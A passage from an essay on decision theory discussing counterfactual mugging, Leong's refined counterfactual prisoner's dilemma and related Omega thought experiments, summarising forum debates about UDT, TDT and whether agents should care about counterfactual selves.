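A problem called extremely counterfactual mugging raises a similar difficulty. Omega gives an award to people it predicts would pay if asked, and asks for money only from people it predicts would refuse. As with the paper, if Omega asks you for money and you believe its prediction, you already know that you will refuse, yet you could still pay. Under UDT, you are willing to pay if asked, so Omega gives you the award instead of asking.

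One commenter thought this answer hid a serious problem. Suppose you know both your own source code and Omega's, so you can calculate what Omega predicts about you. If you would pay, the correct result is that you would pay. A copy of you that Omega asks for money has therefore received a false value for something it can calculate, and its world is logically inconsistent. Agents often have to consider actions they won't take, but they don't usually have a proof of the contradiction. The commenter asked why this copy, which does have one, wouldn't go crazy, since it may be able to use the contradiction to justify any action at all.

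Another participant replied that the copy shouldn't treat the message as knowledge, because you are choosing a policy and the copy that receives "no award" is responsible only for the response to that message. The first commenter was unconvinced, objecting that this requires an agent to respond mechanically to what it hears while taking care not to think about what the words mean. The agent would also have to believe Omega's description of the rules but not its report of the result, and he thought dividing Omega's words this way sounded "very shady". The other participant agreed that UDT had no technical definition of an observation.

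When an agent with the chicken rule hears about Agent X, it faces the same choice between treating the announcement as a premise and treating it as an input to a policy.

The second participant also suggested that an agent needn't have a sensible response to every observation. If you found that your left arm had turned into a blue tentacle, you might well go crazy, but this is so unlikely that you needn't prepare for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the announcement, because Omega's prediction of how you would respond to it determines what happens to you even if you never hear it.

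### Paying for a version of you that isn't real

Counterfactual mugging tests whether you should care about a counterfactual copy when caring costs you money. After a coin toss, Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 if you were willing to pay the $100 on this result. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) and ruled out several easy reasons for paying. You could not commit yourself before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands the same way in almost all parallel quantum worlds, so you can't justify paying by saying that it helps a real double in one of them.

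Before the coin toss, being willing to pay is still worth $4,950 on average. A commenter defended paying by imagining that Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter argued that being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. Someone replied that the coin has already landed and paying can't bring you the $10,000.

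If Omega predicts by simulation, you may have reason to pay even if you care only about real people. Suppose Omega runs the simulation only when the coin lands in your favour, and tells the simulated you that you lost the toss. When you hear that you lost, you are then equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If you care about the real person's money, paying has the same expected value as before the toss, $4,950.

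*Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts counterfactual mugging with a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can work out what the predictor will do. Ignoring what you have worked out in the Newcomb case makes you better off in the situation you are in, whereas the gains in counterfactual mugging go to possible selves that you no longer believe in. A commenter thought that the gains went to other possible selves in both cases. He saw a different distinction: the Newcomb player can destroy the world she is in by choosing differently, while the person Omega asks for $100 exists whatever she does.

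Cooperating with the paper also means that the situation you are in never really occurs, at least with a perfect predictor. This can be an improvement or a loss, depending on v. You can therefore refuse to pay the mugger and still be willing to cooperate with the paper when v is more than 1, because cooperating leaves no real person worse off.

If you do count possible selves, you also have to decide which ones are likely enough to matter. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Being willing to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. (The commenter who worked out a threshold got 31% because he counted the $100 as a tenth of the prize.) Others replied that meeting Omega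 gives you no reason to expect No-mega. Likewise, you can't justify cooperating with the paper by inventing a generous alternative branch that you have no reason to expect.

### Playing against the you who saw the other side

A different game, about an alien abduction, came up under another post called *Counterfactual mugging*. Omega kidnaps you and an alien and tosses a coin to decide which of you chooses what happens. If you get the choice, you can either let the alien die or lose an arm so that both of you go home. Readers pointed out that this wasn't a counterfactual mugging, because Omega hadn't said that the alien would choose as you do.

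One of them noted that it is a Prisoner's Dilemma if you judge strategies before the toss. If you would let the alien die but it would spare you, you lose nothing. If you would both make the sacrifice, you each have a 50% chance of losing an arm, which is better than the 50% chance of dying you would each face if neither would. The worst case is to be the only one willing, because you then either lose an arm or die.

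A commenter then proposed replacing the alien with yourself. Omega tosses a coin and asks you to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the version of you that saw the coin land the other way. Omega knows what that version would have chosen. The commenter thought the answer was clear. They took the lesson of counterfactual mugging to be that you shouldn't defect against your "counterfactual cousins" just because they aren't real.

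Unlike the piece of paper, this opponent reasons as you do. Unless you treat heads and tails differently, you get 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Commenters agreed that you cooperate under UDT. One at first thought that a TDT agent would defect, just as it would refuse to pay the mugger, because neither cooperating nor paying could improve anything real. Another replied that the output of the agent's computation affects the counterfactual version, which affects Omega's real prediction, so a TDT agent would cooperate. The first commenter accepted the correction.

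They then disagreed about how much this showed. One participant said that you could make a TDT agent agree with any UDT decision by drawing a suitable diagram of what depends on what. When someone asked to see the diagram that would make the agent pay the mugger, the answer was that it would have to include the counterfactual world as something the agent cares about. The sceptic replied that making one theory imitate another by changing what the agent wants isn't interesting. The sceptic seems right. In the game against yourself, the counterfactual version's move affects your real payoff, so you have a reason to cooperate even if you don't care what happens to that version.

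#### The refined counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev independently devised a version with money. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Someone who would always pay ends up with $9,900 either way, while someone who would always refuse gets nothing.

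In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong lowers the price and replaces the reward with a penalty. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you the result and the rules, and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope, and if the prediction is that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. These are your losses:

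| Your policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Pay only on heads | $1,000,001 | $0 | $500,000.50 |
| Pay only on tails | $0 | $1,000,001 | $500,000.50 |
| Always refuse | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Once you know that the coin landed heads, refusing saves you $1 whatever you would have done on tails. But if you would reason this way on either result, you lose $1 million however the coin lands. Leong argues against the view that you should stop caring about possible worlds once you observe that you aren't in them.

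A reader said he would refuse, because his other self didn't exist to suffer the punishment. The reply was that Omega would correctly predict that he would have refused on the other result too, and would punish him for it. The damage happens to his real self, not to the counterfactual one he had in mind. Another reader pointed out that Omega offers a bribe in the original game but makes a threat in the refined one, and you might want to refuse a threat to avoid encouraging more. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever know and that Omega won't do anything like this again.

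You can pay in Leong's game without agreeing to pay the mugger. In a discussion of the original version, a critic pointed out that your real self receives the $10,000, because your choice is linked to the one you would have made if the coin had landed the other way. The same reasoning leads you to cooperate with an exact copy. But in counterfactual mugging, your only reason to pay is to benefit a self who doesn't exist. The argument's defender conceded this, but suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent couldn't assume it would make the same choice in both cases.

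Leong's example therefore shows that you can't ignore what your counterfactual selves would do, but it doesn't show that you should care what happens to them, which is what the second position in the thread was about.

### Caring only about the world you observe

In an exchange about the mugger, one participant set out the case for not caring about counterfactual outcomes. A counterfactual is part of how we describe the world, so there is nobody in it to help. The usual reply is that people who pay do better on average, but that average includes the counterfactual outcomes, so the reply can't persuade someone who doesn't already care about them.

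His opponent answered that people who discuss the problem haven't yet seen the coin land. They are deciding how to act in future, and for them both results are still possible and being willing to pay has the higher expected value. A causal or evidential theorist who chose a rule for future muggings on this basis would choose to pay.

The first participant accepted this for future muggings, but not for one that is already in front of you and you never considered in advance. He then supposed that Omega wants to cut off your hand because it would have saved your life if the coin had landed differently. His opponent thought this could still be a good trade, since your life might just as easily have been at stake. The opponent also admitted that the right choice depends on how much you knew at the point from which you judge the policy. For example, it seems sensible to refuse a mugging based on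 the first digit of pi, since you already know that digit.

If you care only about the world you observe, you defect against the paper and get 1. You can still agree with the thread's second position that a counterfactual copy loses nothing by cooperating, but that gives you a reason to cooperate only if you know you are the copy. A real player could follow the same argument and get 0 if the predictor has made a mistake.
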